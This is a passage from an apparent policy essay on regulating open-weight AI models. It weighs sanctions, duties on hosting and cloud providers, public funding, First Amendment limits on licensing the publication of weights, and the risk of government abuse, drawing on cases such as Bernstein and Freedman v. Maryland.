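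Sanctions could frighten foreign developers with business in the United States, but the government would impose them after the distilled model was public. American law limits the president's power to use sanctions against "informational materials" such as books and films, and no court seems to have decided whether model weights count. Even if sanctions made it illegal to pay Moonshot, they might not make it illegal to run a copy of Kimi K3 that somebody already had.

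Honest customers would face more checks and might lose their accounts by mistake. Researchers who compare models, for example, send large numbers of similar questions, which could look like distillation.

### Duties on hosting services

Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the weights of open models, while cloud companies run the models for customers. A government can order a site to remove a file, but anyone who finds another copy can still use it. Rules for cloud companies can do more, because the largest open models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, about as much as eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can hold.

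A cloud company that runs the model could add filters, look for signs of attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Stout argues that the firms providing access to a model are often best placed to act against misuse. American law can also reach these firms even when the developer is in China. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. Some proposals go further and would make companies liable simply for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, an online magazine about law and national security. That would push many cloud companies to stop offering the models, which would have much the same effect as banning their use.

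But customers can avoid these services by renting a bare server and installing Kimi K3 without telling the owner, who sees only that the chips are busy. Checking the identity of large customers would help, but a single server running a model is much harder to notice than the thousands of chips needed to train one. A foreign cloud company might not check its customers at all. Smaller models also keep improving, so over time more of the dangerous work will be possible on hardware that people own.

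Monitoring would also remove one reason for choosing an open model. A bank that rents a server to keep its records private would lose that privacy if the cloud company had to read its requests. Cloud companies might also refuse to help security teams, as closed services did with Hugging Face's staff. A reasonable compromise would be to require monitoring only when the cloud company runs the model, and to let identified organisations run their own copies unmonitored.

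### Public funding

Spending on defences avoids most of these problems because, like mandatory DNA screening, it works whichever model the attacker uses. It takes time, though, and depends on officials choosing the right defences before an attack.

The sums under discussion are small. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop. That would pay for tests and voluntary standards, which identify what needs protecting but don't protect it. OpenAI alone has promised ten times that annual amount in subsidised access over six months.

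Governments can also pay to make open models safer. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to make this a national priority, because otherwise the world will depend on Chinese models. A good American model could attract ordinary businesses and the developers who build on open weights. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available. But if American funding produced a reliable way to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, Chinese developers could copy the method, and the Chinese government would have its own reasons to want them to.

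### Free speech and licences to publish

A US law that required permission to publish weights would probably be challenged in court under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before anyone may speak. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech.

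The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the State Department, under its export rules, refused Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program. He sued and won in the district court, which treated his source code, which people can read, as speech, according to an article in Lawfare. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

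Weights are harder to fit into this precedent, because nobody can read a list of a trillion numbers and learn what its author thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that ChatGPT's answers aren't well understood as one person speaking to another, because nobody at OpenAI necessarily agrees with them. It still accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be treated as speech because they are models of expression. Treating them as speech would make restrictions much harder to defend, though not impossible.

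Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whichever side is right. These could follow the protections the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Under that ruling, a censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film was unprotected. If the same rules applied to AI, the government would have a fixed time to test a model and would then have to persuade a judge that publishing it was too dangerous.

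The American AI Security Act already sets a deadline for the government. The court hearing would be harder to arrange, because a judge might have to assess secret evidence about biological weapons within days.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to publish information may also violate the First Amendment. They describe California as an early test. If the companies win, even the lighter forms of oversight could become difficult.

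### Error and abuse by the state

The US government has already used its power over AI companies in ways that courts and critics have challenged. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. A court blocked parts of these actions 27 days later. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the Pentagon's actions are unconstitutional because the administration wanted to punish the company. Under another directive, issued on 5 June, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

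An official who could refuse permission to publish a model could use that power the same way. Secrecy makes such use harder to detect. Developers outside the August meeting couldn't read the criteria for the testing scheme, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern so important a technology. Export controls have a similar weakness, because Congress exempted most decisions made under them from the court review that usually applies to government agencies.

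R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the June directive showed the government had a "kill switch", which gives people abroad a reason not to rely on American AI. It also argues that the directive helped Chinese developers and failed to contain the capability. It notes that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle had already got results comparable to Mythos Preview's with older open models. R Street wants the government to fund ways to check models and to offer voluntary guidelines. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government favouritism between open and closed models is a greater risk than open models themselves.

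R Street is right about reliability, since a hospital in Brazil that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it whatever happened in Washington. R Street's evidence that the capability had already spread is weaker. Vidoc and Aisle were searching programs in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than starting with no idea where to look. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, and in July Kimi K3 was still far behind American models at building complete attacks. Keeping Mythos closed probably delayed some attackers, even though others could find some of the same flaws.

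The best reply to R Street is that the June directive abused unclear powers, which is a reason to write clear ones. The Commerce Department shut down the models without a new AI law. It sent a private letter that relied on export rules written for other purposes, and it didn't explain what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy it. If Congress creates no proper procedure, officials will probably improvise again in the next emergency. A law could require published criteria, a deadline and a judge's approval, and could forbid officials from using export rules instead.

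That reply is persuasive for closed models, where the government already has the power. It is less persuasive for open models, because a licensing law would give officials a power over publishers that they don't yet clearly have. A hostile administration could stretch the criteria or informally threaten a company without breaking the law. The law would also bind mainly American developers.

How much power the government should have therefore depends partly on what that power could achieve. The government needs very little power over a developer to test a model and publish a warning, but much more to block publication. Congress could limit the power to block publication to models that fail a test for a specific danger, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and make that power expire after a few years. The audit rules in the Great American AI Act would likewise expire after three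 years unless Congress renewed them.
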